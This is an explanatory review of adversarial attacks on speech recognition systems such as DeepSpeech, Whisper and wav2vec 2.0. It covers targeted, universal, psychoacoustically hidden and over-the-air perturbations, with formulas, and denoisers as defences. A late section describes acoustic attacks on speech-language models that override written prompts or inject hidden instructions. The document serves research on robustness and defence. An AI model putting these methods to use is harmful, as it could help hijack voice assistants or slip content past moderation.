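# Adversarial robustness of speech recognition and the role of denoising adversarial autoencoders

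## How speech recognisers work and what an adversarial recording is

Automatic speech recognition (ASR) is the conversion of recorded speech into text by a computer. Dictation software, voice assistants and captioning services depend on it. Modern recognisers are neural networks, which compute their output through a long series of simple arithmetic steps. Engineers set the adjustable numbers in these steps, called parameters, by training the network on recordings with known transcripts. A small, deliberately computed change to a network's input can make its output badly wrong, even though a person notices little or no difference. Researchers first found this weakness in image classifiers. An input changed in this way is called an adversarial example. In speech recognition, it is a recording that sounds like one sentence to a listener but that the recogniser transcribes as another.

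Some countermeasures use a second network to clean the recording before it reaches the recogniser. The denoising adversarial autoencoder is a candidate for this role. It learns to rebuild clean data from corrupted copies, while a separate discriminator network shapes its internal codes. Its inventors built it for images and did not intend it as a defence, so most of the evidence on its value for speech comes from experiments with related denoisers. Understanding those experiments requires knowing what a recogniser computes and how an attacker exploits that computation.

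### From sound to letters

A speech recogniser receives a recording as a list of numbers called samples, each giving the height of the sound wave at one instant. Speech is usually sampled 16,000 times a second, so a three-second request such as "please turn off the kitchen light" is a list of 48,000 numbers. *Audio Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2018) attacks files in which each sample is a 16-bit integer between −32,768 and 32,767. Many programs rescale these values to between −1 and 1.

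Some recognisers take in the samples directly, but most first compute which frequencies are present at each moment. Whisper, a recogniser that OpenAI released in 2022 (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022, *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*), cuts the waveform into windows of 25 milliseconds (400 samples), each starting 10 milliseconds after the one before. A Fourier transform gives the strength of each frequency within a window. Whisper then pools these strengths into 80 bands on the mel scale and takes logarithms to compress the range of loudness. The bands are narrow at low pitches and wide at high ones, roughly as in human hearing. The result is 80 log-mel features per window, or frame. Three seconds of speech give about 300 frames and 24,000 features.

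These steps are differentiable, which means calculus gives the rate at which every feature changes when one sample changes. The network that follows is also differentiable. An attacker who has the whole system can therefore work out, for each of the 48,000 samples, whether raising or lowering it slightly makes a given transcript more likely.

### Three designs

The recogniser must now turn 300 frames into 33 characters, including spaces. Its training transcripts do not mark which frames belong to which letter, and a fixed number of frames per letter would not work because people speak at different speeds. The designs that researchers have attacked most differ mainly in how they align frames with characters.

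The oldest design is the hybrid recogniser, a pipeline of separately trained parts. An acoustic model estimates, for each frame, the probability of each small piece of a speech sound. A lexicon lists the pronunciation of every word, a language model scores how plausible a sequence of words is, and a search program finds the sentence with the best combined score. Tabrej, Deb and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Speech Recognition in the Modern Era*, attribute the move away from this design to the expertise each part required and to errors that passed from one stage to the next. Hybrids can still use modern parts, and Joshi, Kataria and colleagues (2022), in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks on Hybrid Speech Recognition using Joint Adversarial Fine-tuning*, attacked one whose acoustic model is a 12-layer Conformer, a network that combines long-range comparison between frames with local filtering.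 They could compute gradients through the whole pipeline, back to the waveform.

Connectionist temporal classification (CTC), which Graves et al. (2006), in *Connectionist Temporal Classification*, introduced, trains a single network to go from frames to letters. For every frame the network outputs a probability for each letter and for an extra symbol, the blank (∅). A string of one symbol per frame becomes text in two steps: merge repeated symbols, then delete the blanks. A double letter survives only if a blank separates its two halves, which is how "hello" stays distinct from "helo". Many strings collapse to the same text, and CTC adds up the probabilities of all of them:

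$$p(y\mid X)=\sum_{A\in\mathcal{A}(y)}\ \prod_{t=1}^{T}p_t(a_t\mid X)$$

Here X is the audio, T the number of frames, and 𝒜(y) the set of strings that collapse to the text y. Take the word "at" over three frames. Suppose the network gives frame one 0.8 for "a" and 0.2 for blank, frame two 0.3 for "a", 0.4 for "t" and 0.3 for blank, and frame three 0.9 for "t" and 0.1 for blank. Five strings collapse to "at":

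| String | Probability |
| --- | --- |
| a a t | 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.216 |
| a t t | 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.288 |
| ∅ a t | 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.054 |
| a ∅ t | 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.216 |
| a t ∅ | 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.032 |

The sum is 0.806, far more than the probability of any one string. There are around 10⁴⁰ strings for 50 letters over 100 frames (Hannun, 2017, *Sequence Modeling With CTC*), but an algorithm that merges partial strings once they have reached the same point in the text computes the sum efficiently. The training loss is the negative logarithm of p(y | X). Since y need not be what the speaker said, an attacker can put in any sentence short enough for the number of frames and compute how far the recogniser is from outputting it.

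CTC treats each frame's symbol as independent of the others given the audio, so the network learns little about which letters tend to follow which. Engineers often add an external language model to compensate. DeepSpeech, the CTC recogniser most common in early attack research, can run with or without one.

Encoder-decoder recognisers drop the independence assumption. Whisper is of this kind. Its encoder converts a 30-second segment, 3,000 frames, into 1,500 vectors, one for every 20 milliseconds. Its decoder then produces the text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and the probability of each token depends on the audio and on all the tokens before it:

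$$p(y\mid X)=\prod_{i}p(y_i\mid y_1,\dots,y_{i-1},X)$$

At each decoding step, an attention mechanism weights the encoder's vectors by their relevance to the next token, so the model doesn't need an explicit alignment between audio and text. Before the first word, the decoder of a multilingual Whisper model outputs a language token and receives a task token for transcription or translation. Each token depends on the ones before it, so an early error can affect all later output. Radford and colleagues trained Whisper models with 39 million to 1.55 billion parameters on 680,000 hours of audio from the internet.

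A fourth design, the transducer, processes frames much as CTC does and adds a small network that tracks the letters output so far. Tabrej and colleagues describe it as dominant in commercial systems that transcribe while the user is still speaking.

### Counting errors, once for the speaker and once for the attacker

The standard measure of a recogniser is the word error rate (WER). One finds the smallest number of word substitutions (S), deletions (D) and insertions (I) that turns the correct transcript into the recogniser's output, and divides by the number of words N in the correct transcript:

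$$\mathrm{WER}=\frac{S+D+I}{N}$$

If the speaker says "please turn off the kitchen light" and the output is "please turn the chicken light on", the recogniser has dropped "off", replaced "kitchen" with "chicken" and added "on". Three errors in six spoken words give a WER of 50%. The rate can exceed 100% because there is no limit on how many words the recogniser can add. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Speech Recognition Systems* (Żelasko, Joshi and colleagues, 2021) reports one experiment in which a loud attack raised the WER to 486%.

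WER also counts differences that no reader would mind, such as a contraction written out in full. Radford and colleagues standardise spelling and formatting before calculating WER, which cut Whisper's WER by up to half on several datasets. Small differences in WER between papers can therefore come from their formatting rules.

Under attack one error rate is not enough, as an example from Joshi and colleagues makes plain. The speaker says "This is the human ASR output". With no attack, the recogniser outputs "Thus is the real ASR output". An attacker wants "Transfer \$1000 from my account", perturbs the recording, and gets "Transfer a sand from my account". Measured against the spoken sentence, all six words are wrong. Measured against the attacker's sentence, the output has only two errors, "sand" in place of the sum and a stray "a", in five words. (A table in the same paper has "is sand"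 for "a sand". The "is" would then match a spoken word by accident, and the first figure would fall to 83%.)

| Error rate | What it compares | In the example | Defender wants it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Benign, or clean | Spoken words with output when there is no attack | 33% | low |
| Ground-truth | Spoken words with output under attack | 100% | low |
| Target | Attacker's sentence with output under attack | 40% | high |

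A defence can raise the target WER without lowering the ground-truth WER. When Żelasko and colleagues added random noise to protect DeepSpeech 2, the target WER of their strongest attack rose from 5% to at least 80%, but the ground-truth WER stayed at 97% or more. The system no longer produced the attacker's sentence, but its transcript was still unusable. Reporting only the target WER could make this defence look successful. The benign WER is also needed, because a defence that garbles every recording would keep out the attacker's sentence too.

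Researchers disagree about how much untargeted attacks, which aim only to cause transcription errors, matter for speech. Carlini and Wagner consider them usually uninteresting because a misspelled word does little for an attacker, and they count a targeted attack as successful only if the output matches the chosen phrase exactly. But Olivier and Raj (2022), in *There is more than one kind of robustness*, point to platforms that transcribe uploads to filter out hateful speech. An uploader trying to evade such a filter needs only a transcript wrong enough to pass it.

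### Computing the perturbation

Write x for the recording, δ for the perturbation that the attacker adds to it, f for the recogniser, y for the correct transcript and t for the attacker's sentence. The loss L is small when the recogniser gives a sentence high probability. In training, engineers hold the recordings fixed and adjust the parameters to lower the loss. An attacker holds the parameters fixed and adjusts the recording:

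$$\text{untargeted:}\ \max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}L(f(x+\delta),y)\qquad\quad\text{targeted:}\ \min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}L(f(x+\delta),t)$$

The double bars stand for a measure of size and ε for the limit on it. Without the limit the problem is trivial, since the attacker could replace the recording with a different one. (Carlini and Wagner turn the problem round and look for the smallest δ that produces t.)

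A common measure is the L-infinity norm, which is the largest change to any single sample. On the scale from −1 to 1, a limit of ε = 0.001 lets each sample of a 16-bit recording change by up to about 33 steps in either direction, out of the 32,768 steps between zero and full scale. The limit does not restrict how many samples change, and an attacker normally changes nearly all of them.

The quickest attack takes one step. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, computes the slope of the loss with respect to every input value and shifts each value by the full ε in the helpful direction:

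$$\text{untargeted:}\ \delta=\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x),y)\big)\qquad\text{targeted:}\ \delta=-\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x),t)\big)$$

The signs differ because an untargeted attack increases the loss for the right answer, while a targeted attack decreases the loss for a chosen wrong answer. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) gives both forms. Żelasko and colleagues use a plus sign in their formulas for a targeted attack, which contradicts their description of it as minimising the loss.

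Goodfellow and colleagues also suggest why such small shifts have such a large effect. If a model only forms a weighted sum of n inputs, with weights of average size m, then shifting every input by ε to match the sign of its weight changes the sum by εmn. If the weights are all of equal size, random shifts of +ε and −ε mostly cancel and typically change the sum by only εm√n, which is about 126 times less for one second of audio (n = 16,000). Real networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argue that they are close enough to linear for the effect to carry over. One of their experiments fits this explanation. They trained a classifier of handwritten digits with random noise of the same size as the attack, and it still got 86% of the attacked images wrong, against 89% without the noise. A recogniser that copes well with traffic noise or static may therefore be little better at resisting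 an attack.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the step with a smaller stride α and recomputes the slope each time:

$$\delta_{k+1}=\mathrm{clip}_{\varepsilon}\Big(\delta_k-\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x+\delta_k),t)\big)\Big)$$

This is the targeted form. The clip operation returns any sample outside the limit to the nearest allowed value. With ε = 0.01 and α = 0.002, the one-fifth ratio that Joshi and colleagues use, a sample that moves in the same direction every time reaches the limit after five steps. A sixth step would bring the total change to 0.012, and clipping reduces it to 0.01. If the slope then changes sign, the next step reduces the change to 0.008. FGSM cannot make this correction because it takes only one step.

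The strength of a targeted attack therefore depends partly on the number of steps. On Joshi and colleagues' undefended recogniser, with ε = 0.01, the target WER was above 90% after 7 steps and 41% after 500, so a 7-step attack barely tests a defence against targeted attacks.

In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) argued for PGD as a general test. They restarted it from up to 100,000 random points around the same image and found that the runs ended at very similar losses, which suggests that other gradient-based attacks would not do much better. They did not rule out rarer, more damaging perturbations, and their evidence comes from small images.

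### How loud is the perturbation?

Speech researchers often express size as a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) in decibels, which compares the overall strength of the recording with that of the perturbation:

$$\mathrm{SNR}=20\log_{10}\frac{\|x\|_2}{\|\delta\|_2}$$

The L2 norm in this formula is the square root of the sum of the squared samples. A higher SNR means a quieter perturbation, and each increase of 20 decibels (dB) reduces the perturbation's amplitude relative to the original recording by a factor of ten.

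Converting an L-infinity limit into decibels requires knowing how loud the recording is. An FGSM perturbation with ε = 0.001 changes every sample by +0.001 or −0.001, so its root-mean-square value is 0.001. If the recording's root-mean-square value is 0.1, the SNR is 20 log₁₀(0.1/0.001) = 40 dB. For a quieter recording, at 0.02, it is only 26 dB. PGD may change some samples by less than the limit, which raises the SNR. In Olivier and Raj's experiments, limits of 0.005 and 0.0015 corresponded on average to 38 and 49 dB.

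Carlini and Wagner instead use decibels to compare the highest peak of the perturbation with the highest peak of the recording. Their numbers are negative because the perturbation is quieter. If the loud recording above peaks at 0.5, the perturbation with an SNR of 40 dB measures −54 dB on their scale. Misreading that as an SNR of 54 dB would make the perturbation seem five times smaller than it is.

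*Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition* (2021) says that a perturbation becomes hard to notice at a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) of 20 to 25 dB. Olivier and Raj use a stricter threshold for targeted attacks, counting them as successful only above 30 dB. These figures are rules of thumb. A loud sound hides quieter ones at nearby frequencies, so two perturbations with the same SNR can differ a good deal in how audible they are.

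### What the attacker knows

Everything so far assumes a white-box attacker, who has the recogniser and its parameters and can compute gradients through it. A black-box attacker does not have this access. As *Speech Robust Bench* (2024), a set of robustness tests for recognisers, defines the term, a black-box attacker can still submit recordings and see the output, and uses a search method that doesn't need gradients. In *Zero-Query Adversarial Attack on Black-box Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2024), the attacker cannot do even that, and instead prepares the recording on substitute recognisers before playing or uploading it. *SoK* (2020), an overview of attacks on voice systems, uses "black-box" differently, for an attacker who knows only the task, such as that the system transcribes English. It calls an attacker who does not know even the task "no-box".

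An attacker's knowledge of the defence is separate from their knowledge of the recogniser. Let g be a denoiser in front of the recogniser. In a fixed attack, the attacker ignores the denoiser or does not know of it, minimises L(f(x + δ), t), and hopes that the perturbation survives the cleaning. In an adaptive attack, the attacker also has the denoiser and minimises L(f(g(x + δ)), t), using gradients through both networks to look for a perturbation that still works after cleaning. Żelasko and colleagues tried both against a denoising network but called them "black-box" and "white-box", although the attacker had the recogniser's parameters in each case. An attacker could also have the defence without the recogniser, if a public denoiser were placed in front of a private recogniser.

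Joshi and colleagues assume the worst case throughout, in which the attacker has full access to the system, including the denoiser. Few real attackers will have this much access, but the assumption is still the safer one for judging a defence, because the result then does not depend on the denoiser staying secret.

### Two meanings of "adversarial"

The word has two unrelated uses in this literature. In "adversarial example" the adversary is a person with a harmful aim. Adversarial training, in this sense, means training a model on attacked inputs. Mądry and colleagues write it as a contest in which the inner problem is the attack and the outer one adjusts the parameters θ to withstand it:

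$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}L(f_{\theta}(x+\delta),y)\Big]$$

In "generative adversarial network" and "adversarial autoencoder", the adversary is a second network, the discriminator, which learns to tell real samples from generated ones while the first network learns to fool it. This procedure involves no attacker and can be completed without any adversarial examples. Many authors call it adversarial training too. Żelasko and colleagues use the phrase in their introduction for training on attacks, and in their section on defences for training their denoising network against a discriminator. Below, "adversarial training" means only training on attacks, and "discriminator training" means training against a discriminator. The "adversarial" in "denoising adversarial autoencoder" refers to the discriminator, so the name alone is no reason to expect the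 model to resist attacks.

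## Attacks on audio files when the attacker has the model

The easiest attack to study takes place entirely on a computer. The researcher has the recogniser's parameters, edits the samples of an audio file, and passes the file directly to the recogniser, with no loudspeaker, room or microphone involved. These experiments show how much an attacker can do when nothing else interferes, and researchers test most defences against such attacks first.

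### Any sentence from any recording

By Carlini and Wagner's account, the best earlier targeted attack on existing speech could only steer a recogniser towards phrases that sounded like the original. Theirs had no such restriction. They attacked Mozilla's version of DeepSpeech. Using the CTC loss for the attacker's sentence t, they looked for the perturbation that minimises

$$\|\delta\|_2^2+c\cdot L_{\mathrm{CTC}}(f(x+\delta),t)\qquad\text{while}\qquad \mathrm{dB}_x(\delta)\le\tau$$

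The first term keeps the perturbation small, the second pulls the output towards t, and c sets their relative weight. The ceiling τ limits the perturbation's peak relative to the recording's peak, in decibels. Each time the search finds a perturbation that produces t, the attack lowers τ and resumes the search, stopping when it finds no further solution. The reported loudness is therefore roughly the lowest at which this search succeeded.

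Carlini and Wagner took the first 100 test recordings of Common Voice, a public speech collection, and chose ten wrong sentences at random for each. DeepSpeech output the chosen sentence exactly in all 1,000 cases. The perturbation's mean loudness relative to the recording was −31 dB, which puts its peak at about 2.8% of the recording's. The 95% interval ran from −45 dB (0.6%) to −15 dB (18%). Each additional character in the attacker's sentence made the perturbation about 0.1 dB louder.

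They then improved the loss. CTC loss keeps falling as a letter becomes more certain, so the search spends effort on letters that are already right. Their replacement looks at the score z of each symbol at frame i and compares the wanted symbol π with its best rival:

$$\ell_i=\max\Big(\max_{s\neq\pi_i}z_{i,s}-z_{i,\pi_i},\,0\Big)$$

This loss is zero once the target symbol has the highest score. The paper prints the two terms in the reverse order, which contradicts its explanation. The change reduced the mean distortion to −38 dB, but the attack is reliable only against a greedy decoder, which takes the top symbol at each frame. With beam search, which compares many candidate strings, DeepSpeech's output was often close to the target but did not match it.

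The cost of an attack also depends on what the attacker wants:

| Goal | Mean loudness of the perturbation |
| --- | --- |
| A chosen sentence, CTC loss | −31 dB |
| A chosen sentence, improved loss, greedy decoding | −38 dB |
| A chosen sentence hidden in classical music | −20 dB |
| Text at 50 characters a second, the most DeepSpeech can output | −18 dB |
| An empty transcript | below −45 dB |

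Making a model transcribe speech as silence takes much less distortion than making it transcribe a chosen phrase. Carlini and Wagner think this partly explains why longer recordings are easier to attack, because the attacker can silence the sounds that don't fit the target phrase and keep those that do.

FGSM, the one-step attack, could cause errors in DeepSpeech's output but could not make it produce a chosen sentence. Along the FGSM direction, the loss fell quickly at first and then stalled well above the level at which the chosen sentence appears. Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation of adversarial examples, that networks are nearly linear, therefore accounts poorly for targeted attacks on speech, and a defence that stops only FGSM offers little protection.

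The quietest perturbations are fragile. Random noise too weak to change the transcription of an ordinary recording was enough to destroy the attacker's sentence. When Carlini and Wagner included the noise in the optimisation, they obtained a recording that survived it, but the perturbation was about 10 dB louder. Surviving MP3 compression required an increase of about 15 dB. A perturbation made as quiet as possible has no margin for disturbance, so breaking it is weak evidence that a defence works.

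### Hiding the perturbation from the ear

Carlini and Wagner liken −31 dB to the difference between the background noise of a quiet room and a person talking. That describes how loud the perturbation is, but whether anyone hears it also depends on how well louder sounds at nearby frequencies mask it. The masking threshold is the level below which those louder sounds make a sound inaudible. It changes from moment to moment in a recording, and MP3 encoders estimate it to decide which parts of a signal they can discard.

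In *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding*, Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues (2018) used the MP3 model to find where they could add sound rather than remove it. For each short stretch of time and each frequency, they calculated how much louder the perturbation could get before reaching the hearing threshold, and scaled the attack's steps accordingly. The perturbation therefore grows where the speech masks it and stays small elsewhere.

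They attacked Kaldi, an open-source toolkit for hybrid recognisers, trained on sentences read from the *Wall Street Journal*. Hiding the perturbation made the attack harder. On about 70 speech recordings, after 500 steps, the target WER was 2% with no hearing model, 11% when the perturbation could exceed the thresholds by up to 40 dB, 36% with 20 dB of leeway, and 138% with none. Patience recovered much of this loss. In another test they gave the attack up to 5,000 steps, avoided sentences too long for the recording, and counted only perfect transcripts as successes. Between 91 and 98 of 100 attempts then succeeded, depending on the setting. The 98% that the paper advertises belongs to the 40 dB leeway, so it isn't a success rate for perturbations that stay below the hearing threshold. (The actual excess was far smaller than the leeway, about 6.5 dB by their measure, against 10 dB without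 the hearing model.)

In the first listening test, 22 listeners, none of them native English speakers, typed out what they heard over headphones in a soundproofed room. Their WER was 12.59% on the original recordings and 12.61% on the attacked ones, and nobody made out a hidden command. The speech therefore stayed intelligible, but the perturbation may still have been audible, since people can transcribe speech well through a hiss. In a second test, 27 listeners rated attacked versions of speech, music and birdsong against the original. They clearly preferred attacks that used the hearing model to attacks that did not, but they usually rated the original higher still.

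Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, got closer to inaudibility. Their target was Lingvo, an encoder-decoder recogniser from Google. They first found a small perturbation that produced the attacker's sentence, much as Carlini and Wagner had. Then they dropped the limit on amplitude and penalised only the energy above the masking threshold:

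$$L(f(x+\delta),t)+\alpha\cdot\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\max\big(p_\delta(k)-\theta_x(k),\,0\big)$$

Here p is the perturbation's strength at frequency k in decibels, θ is the masking threshold that the recording creates there, and K is the number of frequencies. Energy below the threshold adds no penalty, so the perturbation can grow in amplitude while becoming harder to hear. A limit on the largest sample change would prevent this. The order of the stages matters because the search rarely pushes a large perturbation under the threshold while also fooling the network.

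All 1,000 attacks made Lingvo transcribe the attacker's target sentence. Each used a different recording from LibriSpeech, a collection of read audiobooks, and a target about as long as the original sentence. By comparison, Lingvo transcribed only 58.6% of the unmodified recordings without error.

Qin and colleagues recruited 80 listeners online, excluded three who failed control questions, and compared 100 of their recordings with Carlini and Wagner's attack on the same sentences:

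| Listeners' judgement | Unaltered audio | Carlini and Wagner's attack | Qin and colleagues' attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Heard noise in a single recording | 19% | 66% | 23% |
| Chose the original as more natural than the attacked copy (guessing gives 50%) | – | 82% | 66% |
| Called two recordings identical | 85% (same file twice) | 24% | 76% |

The first row is closest to a real attack, in which the victim has no original for comparison. The difference in that row, between 19% and 23%, was not statistically significant. The second row shows that the perturbation was not completely inaudible. Both studies fed files directly to the recogniser. Making quiet attacks work when played through a loudspeaker in a room is a separate problem, and *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network* (Protopopov, 2026) is among the latest papers to address it.

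### One signal for many recordings

All these attacks start from scratch for every recording, which rules them out for live speech. Carlini and Wagner left open whether a single perturbation could work on any recording. *Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Speech Recognition Systems* (Neekhara, Hussain and colleagues, 2019) showed that one could, at least for untargeted attacks. The algorithm goes through a set of training recordings, skipping any whose transcript the current perturbation already spoils. For each of the others, it looks for the smallest addition that spoils the transcript, adds it to the perturbation, and clips the sum to the allowed size. The additions build on one another because directions that mislead the recogniser on one recording also tend to mislead it on others.

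They computed a signal of about nine seconds on 5,000 Common Voice recordings and tested it on recordings that the algorithm had not seen, cutting it to fit each one. They counted an attack on DeepSpeech as successful only if the number of character edits between the transcripts with and without the perturbation exceeded half the length of the original transcript, which excluded trivial misspellings. The signal succeeded on 89% of recordings at a mean loudness of −32 dB and on 56% at −42 dB. Random noise with the same limit did far worse. The −32 dB signal is about as loud as Carlini and Wagner's average, but it only garbles the transcript instead of producing a sentence the attacker chose.

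Whisper offers a universal attack with a definite target. Its decoder finishes every transcript by producing a special end-of-text token. If that token comes first, the transcript is empty. Raina, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Muting Whisper*, searched for a short sound s that has this effect when placed in front of any recording:

$$\max_{\|s\|_\infty\le 0.02}\ \prod_{j}p\big(y_1=\text{end}\mid s\oplus x^{(j)}\big)$$

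The symbol ⊕ means that s plays before the recording, so the speech itself is unchanged. The product runs over the training recordings, so one sound has to work for all of them. Gradient search found a sound that corresponds to the end-of-text token, although no human speech does.

Raina and colleagues learned a separate 0.64-second sound for each of eight Whisper models, which had 39 million to 769 million parameters, and tested the sounds on 2,939 LibriSpeech recordings. Each sound made its model return an empty transcript for more than 97% of the recordings. For the multilingual medium model, the average transcript shrank from 17.8 words to 0.56. A random sound of the same length had no effect. The learned sounds also produced empty transcripts at least 92% of the time on talks, television broadcasts and volunteers' recordings.

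The attack failed mostly on long recordings. For the medium model, the recordings averaged 43 words in failed attacks and 17 in successful ones. Even when the attack failed, the transcript lost many of its words. Raina and colleagues also measured how strongly the first output token depended on each part of the input. In successful attacks on the medium model, it depended on the prefix more than twenty times as strongly as on the speech, whereas in failed attacks it depended more on the speech. The prefix seems to work by outweighing the speech's influence on the first token, which is harder when the recording is long.

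A sound learned for one Whisper model is unlikely to silence another. When the multilingual medium model translated French into English instead of transcribing it, the attack's success rate fell to 10.5%. Raina and colleagues ran no listening test, and base their claim that people would not notice the prefix on its low amplitude and resemblance to static. They point out that the same sound could help someone get hateful speech past a moderation system or keep a private conversation from being automatically transcribed.

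### Separating the attack from the noise

Any added sound could in principle confuse a recogniser, so before concluding that an attack exploits something specific in the network, researchers have to rule out that it works merely by making the recording noisy. Olivier and Raj had already found that Whisper's strong resistance to random noise does not extend to adversarial perturbations at any model size, and that it withstands untargeted attacks no better than earlier recognisers.

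In *Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR*, Prescott, Lertpetchpun and Narayanan (2026) directly compare adversarial perturbations with random noise to calibrate a later test of audio codecs as defences. They used 1,000 LibriSpeech recordings and two recognisers: Whisper-base and wav2vec 2.0, a network that works on the raw waveform and learns from untranscribed speech before its CTC training. They added to each recording either an untargeted 100-step PGD perturbation or uniform noise, which changes every sample by a random amount within the same limit. With no added signal, the WER was 5.25% for Whisper and 3.94% for wav2vec 2.0.

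| Limit ε | Whisper, noise | Whisper, PGD | wav2vec 2.0, noise | wav2vec 2.0, PGD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.0001 | 5.28% | 6.75% | 3.89% | 5.77% |
| 0.001 | 5.21% | 38.46% | 3.89% | 10.06% |
| 0.005 | 5.51% | 76.78% | 4.02% | 17.38% |
| 0.01 | 5.60% | 82.09% | 4.43% | 23.23% |
| 0.02 | 6.14% | 95.52% | 5.23% | 34.12% |

On the same recordings and at the same limit of 0.001, random noise leaves Whisper's WER unchanged, while PGD raises it by 33 points. The only difference is that PGD uses the gradient of the loss to set the direction and size of each change, while the noise generator sets them at random.

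Loudness cannot account for the 33 points, although an attack can be louder than noise with the same limit. Uniform noise between −ε and ε has a root-mean-square value of ε/√3, while PGD can push every sample to the limit and reach ε, which would make it up to 4.8 dB louder. Prescott and colleagues address this difference with PESQ, an automatic estimate of speech quality on which an unaltered file scores 4.64. At the 0.001 limit, the noisy files score 4.30 and the attacked ones 4.12 for Whisper, so the two sound about equally degraded. The table provides stronger evidence. Noise with a limit of 0.02 is at least 21 dB louder than any perturbation with a limit of 0.001, and it still adds less than one point to Whisper's WER.

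PGD gives only a lower bound on the damage, and the same 100 steps may suit one network better than the other, so the figures do not establish that wav2vec 2.0 is inherently safer than Whisper. The attacks in the bottom rows are also easy to hear. At 0.02, the quality estimate falls to about 1.6 for both noise and attack, which any listener would notice. The rows at 0.001 and below are therefore the most informative.

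A limit on waveform changes also does not cover some newer attacks. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026) alters features that a speech network has learned, then rebuilds the recording with a vocoder, a network that turns features into sound. It reports a WER of 52.96% on Whisper-large for recordings computed on Whisper-small, with little apparent loss of speech quality.

### Language models as accomplices and as targets

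A universal perturbation can be computed before anyone speaks but isn't adapted to what the speaker says, while an attack tailored to one sentence requires having that sentence first. Xie, Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Hearing the Unspoken*, try to tailor the perturbation in advance by predicting the speaker's next words. A recogniser transcribes the opening seconds of an utterance, and the language model Llama 3 8B predicts how the sentence will continue. A generator network then turns the opening audio, its transcript and the prediction into a perturbation for a three-second stretch that follows. The attack is still white-box because Xie and colleagues trained the generator with gradients from wav2vec 2.0 Large.

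At an SNR of 20 dB, the attack raised the corpus-wide WER on LibriSpeech from 2.05% to 35.63%. White noise at the same SNR changed the WER by at most 0.2 percentage points. This control matches the two signals by energy, whereas Prescott and colleagues matched them by peak amplitude, and it leads to the same conclusion.

It is less certain that the attack succeeds because of the predicted words. With no delay between listening and attacking, WER averaged 27.9% over four lengths of opening, against 15.6% for the same generator without text. But the system needs about 0.6 seconds to compute a perturbation, and at delays of half a second and one second, the text added only two to three points on average. In one setting, the version without text did better. Replacing the prediction with a transcript of what the speaker said next usually weakened the attack, which would be odd if foreseeing the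 words helped. The attack with no delay also beat PGD, although PGD had the whole recording and the correct transcript. Xie and colleagues take this as evidence that linguistic context is valuable. But PGD could in principle have found any perturbation that the generator produced, so its lower score shows at least that its search fell short of the optimum.

Language models that accept speech inherit these weaknesses and add new ones, because they also follow instructions. Ma, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Acoustic Adversarial Attacks for Flexible Control of Speech-LLMs*, adapted the muting prefix to Qwen2-Audio, which joins Whisper's encoder to a large language model. A 0.64-second prefix silenced the model on none of the test recordings, while a 3.2-second prefix silenced it on 99.9%. Another prefix overrode the written prompt, so that the model transcribed speech in English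 when asked to translate it into French. A third silenced the model on 92% of the recordings of women and 15% of those of men. *Breaking Audio Large Language Models by Attacking Only the Encoder* (2025) describes a universal perturbation that makes the encoder's output resemble its output for a spoken command. This attack requires no gradients from the language model. The attack in *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (2026) disguises its instructions to the model as natural room reverberation. In *SoundBreak* (2026), an attack on the audio alone cut a model's accuracy from 95.6% to 3.9%, even though the model also received video and text.

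## Attacks through loudspeakers and on models the attacker cannot see

An attacker who wants to command someone else's smart speaker has to play a recording aloud instead of sending the device an audio file, and usually has no access to the model that processes the recording. Researchers have overcome both obstacles, but mostly with perturbations that people can hear, even if they cannot make out the hidden words.

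### What a room does to a perturbation

A microphone in a room picks up each sound several times: directly, and then more faintly after it bounces off walls and furniture. An echo whose path is two metres longer arrives 6 milliseconds later, or 93 samples at the usual sampling rate. A room's impulse response h lists these echoes for one position of the loudspeaker and one of the microphone, with h_k giving the strength of the sound that arrives k samples late. If w is background noise, sample n of the microphone's recording is

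$$r_n=\sum_{k}h_k\,(x+\delta)_{n-k}+w_n$$

The sum mixes every sample with many earlier ones, which destroys much of the pattern the attacker computed. Loudspeakers and microphones also weaken some frequencies. *Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack* (Yakura and Sakuma, 2018) reports that Carlini and Wagner's attack, which never failed on files, did not work at all when played through the air.

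Yakura and Sakuma's remedy was to put the room inside the optimisation:

$$\min_{\delta}\ \mathbb{E}_{h,w}\Big[L\big(f(h*(x+B(\delta))+w),\,t\big)\Big]+c\,\|\delta\|$$

The star stands for the sum over echoes, and the filter B keeps only the part of the perturbation between 1,000 and 4,000 Hz. The average covers random noise and 615 impulse responses from different environments. A perturbation that relies on one room's echoes scores badly in the others, so the search favours perturbations that work in most rooms.

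Researchers hid each of three short phrases in each of two four-second music clips and played them to DeepSpeech, both from a loudspeaker half a metre from the microphone and over FM radio. For all six combinations, they found a version that DeepSpeech transcribed as the target phrase in ten plays out of ten, over both the loudspeaker and the radio. This 100% success rate is partly due to selection, because they played 500 intermediate versions of each attack ten times and reported the quietest one with a perfect score.

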